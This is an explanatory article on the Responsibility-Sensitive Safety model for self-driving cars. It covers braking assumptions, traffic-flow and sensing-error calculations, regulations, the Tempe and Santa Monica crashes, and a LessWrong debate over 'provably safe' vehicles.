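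### Friction, slopes and curves

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines what determines these braking values on a real road. Intel, then Mobileye's parent company, funded the study, and Weast worked at Intel and on RSS. The study is therefore not an independent audit, although some of its conclusions are awkward for Intel.

On a level road, tyres can decelerate a car at no more than μg, where g is 9.81 m/s² and μ is the coefficient of friction between the tyres and the road. Braking at 4 m/s² needs a μ of at least 0.41, and braking at 8 m/s² needs 0.82. Koopman and colleagues point out that μ can be above 1 for some materials. A rigorous proof therefore can't assume a limit on the front car's braking without also restricting the tyres that people may fit.

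A slope changes the calculation in two ways. It reduces the force that presses the car onto the road, and gravity pulls the car downhill. On a downhill slope at angle θ, the greatest braking is

μg cos θ − g sin θ.

Suppose a wet road gives the ego vehicle's tyres just enough grip to brake at 4 m/s² on the level. On a 10% downhill slope, the same grip slows the vehicle at only about 3.0 m/s², which matches the faulty value in the first calculation. The front car's braking also falls, from 8 to about 7 m/s², so the impact speed is a little lower than in that calculation, at 9.4 m/s. On a dry road, the ego vehicle would have enough grip to make up the difference by braking harder.

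In a bend, the tyres have to turn the car as well as slow it. If the surface provides 5 m/s² in total, a car taking a curve of radius 100 m at 20 m/s uses 4 m/s² to turn and has 3 m/s² left for braking. The car can brake harder as it slows down.

Overheated or wet brakes, worn tyres and damaged actuators can all reduce the ego vehicle's braking below b. The front car, on the other hand, may brake harder than assumed if its owner has fitted better brakes or tyres. Most vehicles are not designed to brake harder than 1 g (9.81 m/s²), but Koopman and colleagues doubt that this limit holds for every vehicle on public roads.

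Braking depends on the grip under each tyre during the stop, so measuring the road's average grip is not enough. In snow, the front car may brake on a cleared track while the ego vehicle, slightly to one side, is on ice.

Koopman and colleagues calculated the safe distance for different braking ranges, with both cars at 25 m/s and a response time of half a second. These are some of their results, in metres:

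| Ego vehicle's braking | Front car brakes at up to 0.3 g | Front car brakes at 0.7 to 1.0 g | Front car may exceed 1 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.1 g | 621.0 | 695.3 | 727.2 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 g | 25.7 | 100.1 | 131.9 |
| 0.6 to 1.0 g | 2.2 | 40.5 | 72.4 |
| Above 1 g | 1.4 | 16.7 | 48.6 |

Each figure uses the worst values in its range. The last column sets no upper limit on the front car's braking, so its figures equal the ego vehicle's entire stopping distance, as though the front car stopped instantly. The first row represents ice. A car that always allowed for ice would leave a gap of well over half a kilometre in front of it, even on a dry road.

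The original RSS formula can fail when the ego vehicle has better brakes than the front car, and some of the smaller figures depend on a correction for this case. Koopman and colleagues also calculate how far the gap shrinks before the two speeds become equal, and use that distance if it is larger than the one from the original formula. In the earlier example of such a crash, this raises the calculated safe distance from 6.25 m to the correct 12.5 m.

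### Different limits for different conditions

To avoid using the worst case everywhere, Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the conditions in which a car may drive into many small regions, called *micro-operational design domains*. One region might cover flat, dry motorway at 54 to 56 mph, and another steep roads with patches of ice. Each has its own limits on braking, and engineers prove the car safe within those limits. The car's software estimates which region applies and uses the matching safe distance.

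The safety formula contains no probabilities, because an average or a likely value would no longer support a proof. The software uses probability only to choose the region. If the temperature is near freezing and it has rained recently, the software should choose a region that allows for ice, even if the sensors haven't detected any. It can also use weather reports and messages from other cars as evidence, and the car could occasionally test its own brakes. A manufacturer could start with a cautious car that drives below 20 km/h in most conditions, then permit higher speeds as engineers validate more regions.

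This separates the part of the safety argument that is proved from the part that is estimated. But the induction must also hold when the ego vehicle changes region. Suppose the ego vehicle is 40.375 m behind the front car on a dry road, with b = 4 m/s², and reaches a wet stretch where b = 3 m/s². The safe distance immediately rises to 58.75 m, so the ego vehicle is no longer in a safe state, even though it obeyed every rule of the previous region.

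The rear car should switch to the new limit before it reaches the wet stretch. If the front car stays at 20 m/s, the rear car can make the existing gap safe under that limit by slowing to about 17 m/s. Koopman and colleagues recommend switching early for bridges in near-freezing weather, which a car can identify from a map and a thermometer. A car can't prepare this way for a sudden cargo spill, which they list among the events that break the assumptions of RSS. They leave the full mathematical framework for changing regions to future work.

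In the worst conditions, no following distance is enough. In one example, the front car slides down one side of an icy valley, up the other, and then backwards into the ego vehicle, which is also sliding.

### Caution and traffic flow

Longer gaps leave room for fewer cars. Suppose every car is 5 m long, travels at 20 m/s and keeps exactly the safe distance. Each then takes up 45.375 m of road, and 20 × 3,600 / 45.375, or about 1,590, pass a given point in an hour. The guaranteed braking has a large effect on this figure:

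| Guaranteed braking b (m/s²) | Safe distance (m) | Vehicles per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58.75 | 1,130 |
| 4 | 40.4 | 1,590 |
| 5 | 29.4 | 2,100 |
| 8 | 12.8 | 4,040 |

When both cars travel at the same speed v, the sample values reduce the safe-distance formula to

d_min = 0.375 + 0.75v + v²/16.

The last term comes entirely from the difference between b and B. If both are 8 m/s², it disappears, and the safe distance grows only in proportion to speed.

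The figure of 4,040 vehicles an hour is a theoretical limit. The rules would require a car that is too close to its neighbours in front and behind to brake at exactly 8 m/s². It would also need a friction coefficient (μ) of at least 0.82 at all times, which rules out many wet roads.

In *Vision Zero*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018) argue that safety and traffic flow are compatible. The title refers to a 1997 Swedish policy that aimed to eliminate road deaths and serious injuries, partly through measures such as speed bumps. They object that cutting speeds from 50 to 30 km/h lengthens journeys by 66%. They propose a system for human-driven cars that leaves speed limits unchanged and intervenes only when the driver comes too close to the car ahead.

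Existing automatic emergency braking waits until a collision is a second or two away at the current speeds. If a car travelling at 10 m/s is 3 cm behind one travelling at 9.99 m/s, a collision is three seconds away, so the system does nothing. The proposed system would start braking as soon as the gap fell below the RSS safe distance. It would limit the *jerk*, the rate at which braking increases, so that the car braked gently at first and didn't surprise its driver or the driver behind. The usual inductive safety proof still works with this braking profile.

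The paper contains no calculation or simulation of traffic flow, and its comparison with lower speed limits conflates journey time with throughput, the number of cars that pass in an hour. Slower driving lengthens each journey but need not reduce throughput. With the sample values, a lane of cars that keep the safe distance carries about 1,800 an hour at 50 km/h and 1,880 at 30 km/h. The maximum is about 1,890, at 33 km/h. Above that speed, the road space each car needs grows by a larger percentage than its speed.

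Gentle braking also requires a longer gap. The paper leaves the jerk limit open, so the following values are illustrative. They assume that the ego vehicle starts braking immediately from a steady 20 m/s and builds up to 4 m/s²:

| Jerk limit (m/s³) | Safe distance (m) | Vehicles per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34.8 | 1,810 |
| 2 | 44.3 | 1,460 |
| 1 | 62.3 | 1,070 |

Whether these figures would slow traffic depends on how people drive now. If drivers on a busy road keep a gap of 1.5 seconds at 20 m/s, the lane carries about 2,060 cars an hour, and enforcing the 40.375 m gap would reduce that by almost a quarter. On a road with few cars, it would make hardly any difference. These calculations assume steady flow, so they don't include the traffic jams that would be avoided by preventing crashes.

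The claim about flow is therefore plausible for a future in which all cars react quickly and have good brakes with nearly equal limits, but it is doubtful for today's mix of vehicles. The paper's other main figure, that the system could eliminate about 99% of crashes, is weakly supported. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues derive it by assuming that the system fails in at most one in a hundred dangerous situations, and they give no measurement of that failure rate.

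### Comparison with recorded driving

Recordings of ordinary traffic can show how far RSS distances differ from the gaps drivers leave. An analyst takes each car's position and speed at every moment, calculates the RSS distance, and counts how often the actual gap is shorter. Such work has often used German motorways. *eRSS-RAMP* (2024), which presents a motion planner that follows extended RSS rules, cites parameter studies of car-following and overtaking on these roads, as well as highD, a dataset of vehicle movements recorded by drone.

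The share of time in "violation" depends heavily on the parameters, so a percentage means little without them. At 20 m/s, a driver 30 m behind another car is in violation if b is 4 m/s², but not if b is 6 m/s², because the safe distance is then only 22 m. Published response times also vary. *SafeCast* (2025), a system for predicting the movements of other vehicles, uses 0.8 s for motorways, compared with 0.3 s in the calibration study that Hasuo cites. With the other sample values unchanged, the longer time raises the safe distance from about 34 m to 50 m.

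Speed matters as well, because RSS distances grow faster than the gap under a fixed rule of thumb such as two seconds:

| Speed | Two-second gap (m) | RSS safe distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 19 m/s (68 km/h) | 38 | 37.2 |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 60 | 79.1 |
| 36.1 m/s (130 km/h) | 72.2 | 109 |

A careful driver who always leaves two seconds would thus be in violation for an entire fast motorway journey.

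A violation means that the driver could not be sure of stopping in time if the front car braked at B and the ego vehicle achieved only b. It doesn't mean that a crash was likely, since front cars rarely brake that hard and most cars can brake harder than the assumed minimum. A driver may also see several cars ahead and begin to slow before the nearest one does, which the two-car formula doesn't account for.

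A high violation rate does not prove that the RSS distance is too long, because short gaps do cause crashes. UDV, the German insurers' accident research group, began its study *Distance-related behaviour on motorways* partly because crashes due to insufficient distance were increasing. Researchers would have to link short gaps to crashes or near-crashes to find out which violations matter.

Other researchers choose the parameters using recorded driving. *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety*, by Huang, Elli, Weast and colleagues, proposes a method for calibrating RSS on everyday driving. *SafeCast* also estimates acceleration and braking limits from data, because these limits vary with the surface, the weather, the vehicle and the driver. This makes its predictions more realistic and less cautious.

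Values fitted to human driving are useful for prediction but a poor basis for a proof. The theorem assumes a limit on how hard the front car will brake. Everyday recordings contain few emergency stops, so the hardest braking recorded may be well below what the same cars can do. Fitting the parameters to the recorded gaps would also make the comparison circular, since the analyst would have chosen the values that make human drivers look safe.

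### Who sets the values

RSS defines the quantities but leaves their values to manufacturers and regulators. Intel's *Parameter Discussion* describes the values in the RSS software library as "only suggestions and open for discussion". According to the Arizona Commerce Authority's *Naturalistic Driving Behavior*, an Arizona project that includes Mobileye aims to choose representative values from existing US driving data.

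The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers published IEEE 2846, the international engineering standard on the subject, in April 2022. The standard lists the assumptions about other road users that a developer must consider in each of several common situations. When one car follows another, the developer must assume a maximum braking for the car in front. If there is also a car behind, the developer must also assume that driver's maximum acceleration, minimum braking and maximum response time. A presentation of the standard by IEEE (2022) shows these limits as symbols, without numbers.

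The standard calls for "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, defined as behaviour that is technically possible and happens at a credible or measurable rate. B = 8 m/s² is therefore hard to defend on a dry road, where many modern cars can brake harder. The same presentation quotes a German rule that lets an automated car assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². Adopting the German figure in the running example would add 5 m to the safe distance.

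IEEE 2846 covers the behaviour of other road users, so it leaves the ego vehicle's guaranteed braking to the manufacturer. In the example, an error in that value caused the worse crash. According to the working group's web page, IEEE's *WG*, the standard also excludes errors in perception and prediction and does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

IEEE 3321, published in April 2025, extends it with guidance on finding and validating the missing values. An amendment, IEEE 2846a, adds more situations and types of road user. According to an IEEE status report (2026), the amendment's approved draft was on sale in May 2026, with the formal version due that summer. The working group's eight voting members are companies, including Waymo, Nvidia and Zoox but not Mobileye. Regulators sometimes attend as observers.

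Governments have set some numbers themselves. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without further input from the driver. The original version allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and the version in force since January 2023 allows 130 km/h. Up to 60 km/h, it sets minimum following distances for cars that come close to the RSS distances with the sample values:

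| Speed (km/h) | Regulation 157 (m) | RSS safe distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| 40 | 15.6 | 16.4 |
| 60 | 26.7 | 30.2 |

Above 60 km/h, the ego vehicle must follow the distance rules of the country it is in. At any speed, it must also avoid hitting a car ahead that brakes at full force, unless that car has just cut in too closely. The ego vehicle would have to guarantee braking of about 4.4 m/s² instead of 4 m/s² to meet this requirement from the minimum distance at 60 km/h, with the other sample values unchanged.

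The regulation treats cut-ins differently from RSS. The automated car must avoid a collision if the time left before impact at the current speeds is greater than

v_rel/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v_rel is the difference in speed. This allows 0.35 seconds to react and then braking at 6 m/s². If the other car is 5 m/s slower, the limit is about 0.77 seconds, or a gap of 3.8 m. The RSS safe distance for speeds of 20 and 15 m/s is 51.3 m. The legal duty therefore applies even when the gap is far too short for the RSS guarantee, but only if the other car holds its speed and its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

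When changing lanes, the automated car must allow for drivers who speed. If it detects no car approaching in the next lane, it must assume that one is just beyond its sensor range, travelling 30 km/h above the speed limit, up to 160 km/h.

Regulation 157 covers only lane-keeping systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that on 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted Regulation 185, the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. The forum also drew up a parallel Global Technical Regulation. The new rules will require each manufacturer to run a safety management system and present a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a note on the January draft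 of the parallel regulation, explains that this approach replaces a single pass mark for performance. A manufacturer that relies on RSS would presumably have to defend its choice of b and B in the safety case.

Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early October 2026. The United Nations (2026) formally notified its member countries of the text, which it still called a draft, on 30 July, and countries can object or decline to apply it. Regulation 157 entered into force exactly six months after its own notification, according to the United Nations treaty record. On the same timetable, Regulation 185 would take effect at the end of January 2027. Officials are also preparing guidance on what evidence manufacturers should provide, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists a revised draft due in September 2026.

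## Sensing errors, real collisions and the dispute over provable safety

Even if the values of b and B are correct, the car can only estimate the other inputs to the safe-distance formula, the gap and the two speeds, from its sensors. The proofs are about the true state of the road, but the check in the car uses these estimates. If the estimated state differs from the true one, the check may approve an action that is actually unsafe. The inductive step then no longer guarantees that the next state is safe.

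### A gap overestimated by 5 metres

In the running example, both cars travel at 20 m/s and the safe distance is 40.375 m. Suppose the true gap is 35.375 m but the sensors measure it as 40.375 m, so the gap just passes the check. In the worst case, the ego vehicle has 5 m less than it needs to stop and hits the stationary front car at about 6.3 m/s (23 km/h). The impact speed is the same as in the earlier example where the front car braked at 10 m/s² instead of 8 m/s².

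A real car would probably avoid the collision, since braking at 4.4 m/s² would be enough and most cars can do that on a dry road, but the theorem assumes only braking at b.

A larger margin repairs the proof if the error has a known limit. Suppose engineers can show that the reported gap is never more than 5 m too long. The check then requires a reported gap of 45.375 m, which means a true gap of at least 40.375 m, and the induction works as before. The price is some road space: at 20 m/s, a lane carries about 1,430 cars an hour instead of 1,590. Errors in the speeds need their own margins:

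| Error | Extra distance needed (m) |
|---|---|
| Gap overestimated by 5 m | 5.0 |
| Front car's speed overestimated by 1 m/s | 2.4 |
| Ego vehicle's speed underestimated by 1 m/s | 5.9 |
| All three | 13.3 |

Distance errors usually grow with distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider it unrealistic for reasonably priced sensors to locate a car 150 m away to within 10 cm, but feasible to within 10%, or 15 m. At the distances in the example, a 10% error would raise the required reading to about 44.4 m.

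Sideways errors are harder to tolerate. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car travelling at 30 m/s with a stationary vehicle 150 m ahead. The car must immediately start braking at 3 m/s² if that vehicle is in its lane, but can drive on if it is on the roadside. The two positions may be only 5 m apart, so an error of just over 3% of the distance is enough to confuse them. The researchers therefore measure sideways position relative to the lane, as a fraction of its width.

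No margin on distance makes up for an object the sensors miss completely, because the computer forms no constraint for a car it hasn't detected. If the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s and first detects a stationary car 30 m ahead, in the worst case it hits that car at about 16.8 m/s (61 km/h).

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this kind of error, in which the sensing system treats a dangerous situation as harmless, a safety-critical *miss*. The opposite error is a safety-critical *ghost*, in which the system treats a harmless situation as dangerous. A ghost can also cause a crash if the car brakes hard at high speed with another car close behind.

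### Margins that depend on what the car can see

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) tries to connect the margin to the quality of the sensing through a *perception contract*, which specifies the readings that a perception system may produce in each true state. The computer uses the contract to list every true state that could have produced a given reading, ranks those states by risk, and acts as though the riskiest were real. For a car keeping to its lane, the risk can be its distance from the centre line. In the two-car example, a reading of 45.375 m could come from a true gap as short as 40.375 m, so the car would act on 40.375 m.

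The paper proves that the corrected system preserves the safety invariant if the perception system conforms to its contract. The ranking of states by risk must also ensure that any action that is safe in a riskier state is safe in a less risky one. This is easy to arrange for a single gap but harder with a car on each side, because a position farther from one neighbour is closer to the other.

The contract also has trouble with missed objects. If it allows the sensors to miss a car at any distance, the riskiest state always includes an unseen car just ahead, and the ego vehicle can never move. If it rules out such misses, someone has to show that a neural network never makes them.

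*VLM-CASE* (2026) keeps the RSS formula for following distance and adds a term for poor visibility. The term grows with speed and is zero when the view ahead is perfect. A moderate loss of visibility adds little distance, while a severe loss adds nearly the full buffer for that speed. For illustration, suppose the full buffer at 20 m/s is 15 m and the added distance is this buffer times the square of the fraction of visibility lost. Losing 30% then adds about 1.4 m, and losing 90% adds about 12 m.

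A sensible driver does the same in fog, but the size of the buffer is a design choice. The safety proof covers sensing errors only if the buffer is at least as large as the worst error and the car correctly estimates how well it can see.

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) tests a different requirement: the perception system must become confident about an object before the car is within stopping distance of it, and must stay confident. If its confidence drops, the car may release the brakes too early. The study treats stable perception as necessary but not sufficient for safety, since the planner can still make a mistake.

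The consequences of an error also depend on where the car is. In the model of *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), a perception failure with a given probability reduces safety more on the open road than at a junction if the car is driving fast, and more at a junction if it is driving slowly. A single error rate for the whole system doesn't show this difference. A developer with limited money should therefore improve perception for fast, open roads first.

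### From 10⁹ hours to 10⁵

The RSS paper's target is less than one safety-critical sensing mistake per 10⁹ hours of driving. By its own argument about test miles, checking this directly would require over 10⁹ hours of recorded driving, as much as 3.3 million American cars are driven in a year. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose building three sensing subsystems that use different technologies and testing each one separately. Each subsystem classifies the current situation as dangerous or not, and the car follows the majority.

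The car then misses a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it. Suppose each has a probability p of missing a danger in a given hour. If their errors were independent, any particular pair would fail together with probability p². There are three pairs, so the car would miss a danger with probability at most 3p². The same bound would apply to ghosts, so the total would be at most 6p².

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues don't assume perfect independence. They assume that for any two subsystems and either type of error,

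P(both err) ≤ c × P(first errs) × P(second errs),

where c is a constant. Perfectly independent errors satisfy this with c = 1. The bound then becomes

P(miss or ghost) ≤ 6cp².

With c = 1, a target of 10⁻⁹ requires p to be about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, or one error of each type in about 77,000 hours. This is where the paper's figure of 10⁵ comes from. A tester who wants 95% confidence needs about 230,000 hours without an error, which is three times as long but the same order of magnitude.

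The majority vote is a compromise between the two types of error. If any single subsystem could trigger emergency braking, the car would miss fewer dangers, but the ghost rates would add up to about 3p.

Mobileye makes similar claims elsewhere. *AV safety demands true redundancy* describes two complete subsystems and says that separating them can reduce the data needed for validation from millions of hours to tens of thousands. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) puts a human driver's chance of a crash at about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Two independent sensing channels, each only as good as a human, would both fail with probability 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, 50,000 times lower.

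### How independent the errors have to be

The result depends heavily on c:

| c | Largest permitted p per hour | Hours per error of each type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 77,000 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 770,000 |
| 10,000 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.7 million |

Ordinary conditions can produce a value of 100. Suppose all the errors happen in the worst 1% of hours, for example in thick fog, and are independent within those hours. Each subsystem's error rate in those hours is then 100p, and the chance that a given pair fails together in a randomly chosen hour is 0.01 × (100p)² = 100p². With p at 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, the combined system makes a mistake once in 10 million hours instead of once in a billion.

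Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues support their assumption by comparing sensors. Bad weather affects cameras but not radar, and stray metal objects affect radar but not cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, but in different ways. A camera may miss an object, while lidar may register the droplets as an object. They add that a subsystem working in difficult conditions will require slower driving, which makes an unnecessary emergency stop less dangerous.

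These are good reasons to expect some independence, but they don't give a value for c. An article carried by MacSurfer says it is a big leap to assume that sensors with different weaknesses will have unrelated failures. It reports that Koopman was sceptical too, though he praised Mobileye for stating its assumptions. The bound allows some correlation, so the article overstates how much independence the paper needs. But weather isn't the only thing that could make subsystems fail together. Engineers may train them on the same kinds of scenes, and an unusual object could confuse all of them.

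The data used to validate each subsystem provide almost no information about c. Suppose a tester runs all three subsystems on the same 230,000 hours and records no errors. At 95% confidence, the tester can conclude that a given pair fails together less than once in 77,000 hours. The same limit applies to one subsystem alone, and it would hold even if the two always failed together. Showing directly that a pair fails together as rarely as the calculation requires would take about 18 billion hours.

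The 10⁵-hour figure is therefore plausible for testing each subsystem but unproven for the whole system. Engineers could learn more about c by deliberately recording in fog, heavy rain and low sun, where joint failures are most likely.

Mobileye's later statements use a less demanding benchmark. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) discusses the average time between failures relative to that of human drivers. According to AEEmobility's summary, *New safety architecture for autonomous driving*, the accompanying paper requires this time to be at least as long as for humans and the system to take no unreasonable risks. Mobileye still aims for the longest time it can achieve between perception failures, and counts only errors that inevitably lead to a crash.

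### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had converted into a self-driving test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed how the software had interpreted her:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
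|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
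| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

The SUV had enough room to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was 74 m from the point of collision and travelling at about 20 m/s. With the sample values used here, it needed about 65 m to stop.

Some premises of a safety proof failed in this crash. The estimated state was wrong because the software discarded the woman's past positions each time it changed her classification, so it could not work out that she was moving steadily across the road. The assumed limits on behaviour were also wrong, because Uber had not designed the software to consider pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk. The software never classified her as a pedestrian.

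The third premise is that the car can always begin its emergency manoeuvre. When Uber's software detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the human operator time to take over. Uber had added this delay because it worried about false alarms, but the delay also made the effects of a missed detection worse. With the sample values, adding one second to the response time raises the stopping distance at 20 m/s from 65 m to 98 m. After that second, the software still did not brake hard, because Uber had designed it not to when a collision was unavoidable. The SUV hit the woman at 39 mph. The operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, had been looking down for most of the last six seconds.

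The crash isn't a counterexample to RSS, since nothing in the NTSB's description suggests that Uber used it. The recorded facts also don't show that an RSS check would have prevented the collision. If the check had relied on the same software, it would have treated the pedestrian as a stationary object or a vehicle in the next lane for most of the approach, and could have let the SUV continue.

A more independent system might have done better. Volvo's own emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, and Volvo later simulated what the braking would have done. The simulated car avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the result is rather optimistic.

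It was switched off, according to Volvo and Uber, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals, and because the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. A second system can thus create new shared failures, which is relevant to the redundancy argument. Uber's SUV also had lidar, radar and cameras, none of which reported a fault. The error occurred in the single classification and prediction process that received all their data.

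After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its classification changes, and to brake in an emergency even if braking can only reduce the impact. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber told the NTSB the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Uber made this assessment itself, knowing what had happened.

### Santa Monica, 2026

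On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account based partly on video. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane at a stop sign. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly through the gap between it and the large SUV ahead. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph. It braked but hit her, and she reported minor injuries. NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

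Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before contact. If that is right, the sensing worked and the braking worked. In terms of RSS, the premise that failed was the 2018 paper's assumption that a hidden pedestrian will not step into the road. (There is no indication that Waymo uses RSS.)

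Waymo adds that, according to its model, an attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. This compares only reactions and doesn't consider whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly past a queue of cars outside a school at drop-off time.

Waymo's figures suggest that a small difference in speed would have mattered. At a given braking rate, the distance needed to slow down is proportional to the difference between the squares of the starting and final speeds, here 17² − 6² = 253. A car braking from the same point and just as hard would have stopped before contact from any speed up to √253 ≈ 15.9 mph. From 25 mph, the speed limit at that spot, it would have hit her at about 19 mph. The calculation relies on Waymo's approximate speeds, which the NTSB has not fully confirmed.

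A 15 mph limit ended about 40 feet before the point of collision. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that the car was probably breaking that limit moments earlier. The car may have been speeding there, but the published figures don't establish it, because a car leaving the zone at 15 mph could have reached 17 mph in time by accelerating gently, at about 0.7 m/s².

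In the *ODI Resume* (2026) that opened its own investigation, the US road-safety regulator NHTSA asks whether the car exercised appropriate caution so close to a school, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. That question goes beyond whether the car braked promptly once the girl was visible. A check that allowed for a child behind each stationary car might have required a lower speed. Whether it would have prevented this collision depends on the girl's speed and the car's distance from the queue, neither of which has been published.

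### The exchange over "provably safe" cars

In 2024, users of the forum LessWrong discussed how much a proof with such premises is worth. In *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, David Manheim answered critics of "provably safe AI", the idea that engineers should prove that an AI system meets an exact safety requirement in a stated model of the world. He offered autonomous vehicles as a case where the idea could work soon, and said his claim was much narrower than the ones people usually debated.

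Manheim's proposal has three parts. The car's basic software would run on code that engineers have proved free of certain faults. RSS would define which actions are allowed, and a simple, verified program would block any neural network command that broke those rules. Ordinary reliability engineering would supply failure rates for the sensors. If all three parts worked, engineers would know an upper limit on the car's risk of causing a crash.

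A commenter whom Manheim addresses as Oliver called this a total misrepresentation of RSS. He said the rules did not mention pedestrians and left out most causes of driving problems, such as slippery roads, software that misreads the road layout, and obstructions that force cars off the road. He accepted that the proofs were valid, but only in a very simplified world, and said the whole issue was how to get from that world to a real road.

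Manheim replied that the RSS paper covers pedestrians and unmarked roads, and that slippery surfaces belong to the engineering part of his proposal. Another commenter, Martin Randall, found that Mobileye's web page on the rules mentioned children in a school drop-off zone. Oliver conceded that the paper discusses pedestrians, but called its treatment extremely cursory and said it assumes pedestrians also follow the rules.

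He also caught an error in Manheim's post, which said that cars following RSS would only "have" accidents if their sensors were wrong. Manheim agreed that he should have written "cause", corrected the post, and added exceptions for pedestrians who jump out and for events such as lightning strikes. But he maintained that responsible behaviour was the right goal, because a system that had to prevent all harm would need control over everybody else.

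Oliver and Manheim were each partly right about pedestrians. Oliver suspected that RSS would permit very reckless driving among them. Manheim answered with the paper's 50 cm rule for a person standing in a residential street, which is a good answer for pedestrians in plain view. Oliver's suspicion has more support when pedestrians are hidden, because of the assumption that failed in Santa Monica.

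Machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich made a more general objection. He described the proposal as standard safety engineering, which deals well with known hazards and component failure rates. He argued that perception is different because the system has to detect its own uncertainty. He considered this problem solved for situations that resemble the training data. For new kinds of object, the system needs an internal representation that separates the unfamiliar from the familiar, and he believed nobody could guarantee one. Toddlers, kangaroos and new kinds of personal transport also move in ways that are hard to predict. He concluded that "safety in an open world cannot be proved".

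Dietterich added that a proof before release isn't enough, because systems drift toward higher risk as organisations cut budgets and lose staff. Somebody has to keep monitoring near misses and updating the design.

Manheim accepted the general claim but denied that it refuted the narrow one. He compared it to software security, where proving that code has no known technical weakness is worthwhile even though a criminal can still trick an employee into revealing a password. Dietterich then suggested the name "provable safety modulo assumptions", meaning safety that holds if a stated list of assumptions is true. Researchers would measure progress by how far they can shrink the list. Manheim liked the idea and added the phrase to his title in square brackets.

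After these concessions, nobody in the exchange was claiming that RSS rules out all accidents, but they still disagreed about the sensors. Manheim's proposal needs a dependable estimate of the failure rate, and he considered estimating hardware reliability a solved problem, except for deliberate attacks. That is reasonable for a broken radar unit but much less convincing for Tempe, where the hardware worked and the software misinterpreted what the sensors detected. The difficulty of measuring c also supports Dietterich.

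Another commenter doubted that a simple program could supervise a neural network. Either it would block so much that the car could not drive well, or nobody could prove that the remaining actions were safe. Manheim thought the task manageable, because most of the rules come down to limiting speed and keeping distances. In the Munich recordings, the check rejected at most 1.64% of a human driver's commands, which suggests that such a program need not block too much. Proving that the remaining actions are safe still depends on the premises about sensing and behaviour.

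The remaining dispute is about responsibility. One commenter asked who causes a crash on an icy road that the city could have salted earlier, and doubted that equations could settle questions that courts find difficult. Oliver said that neither he nor Manheim really cared about responsibility, only about whether certain outcomes could be ruled out. Manheim thinks people ordinarily use "safe driver" to mean one who behaves responsibly. The Santa Monica collision shows that these two standards can give different results. Under the 2018 rules, a car that braked as promptly as Waymo describes would probably not be responsible, but it would still have hit the child.
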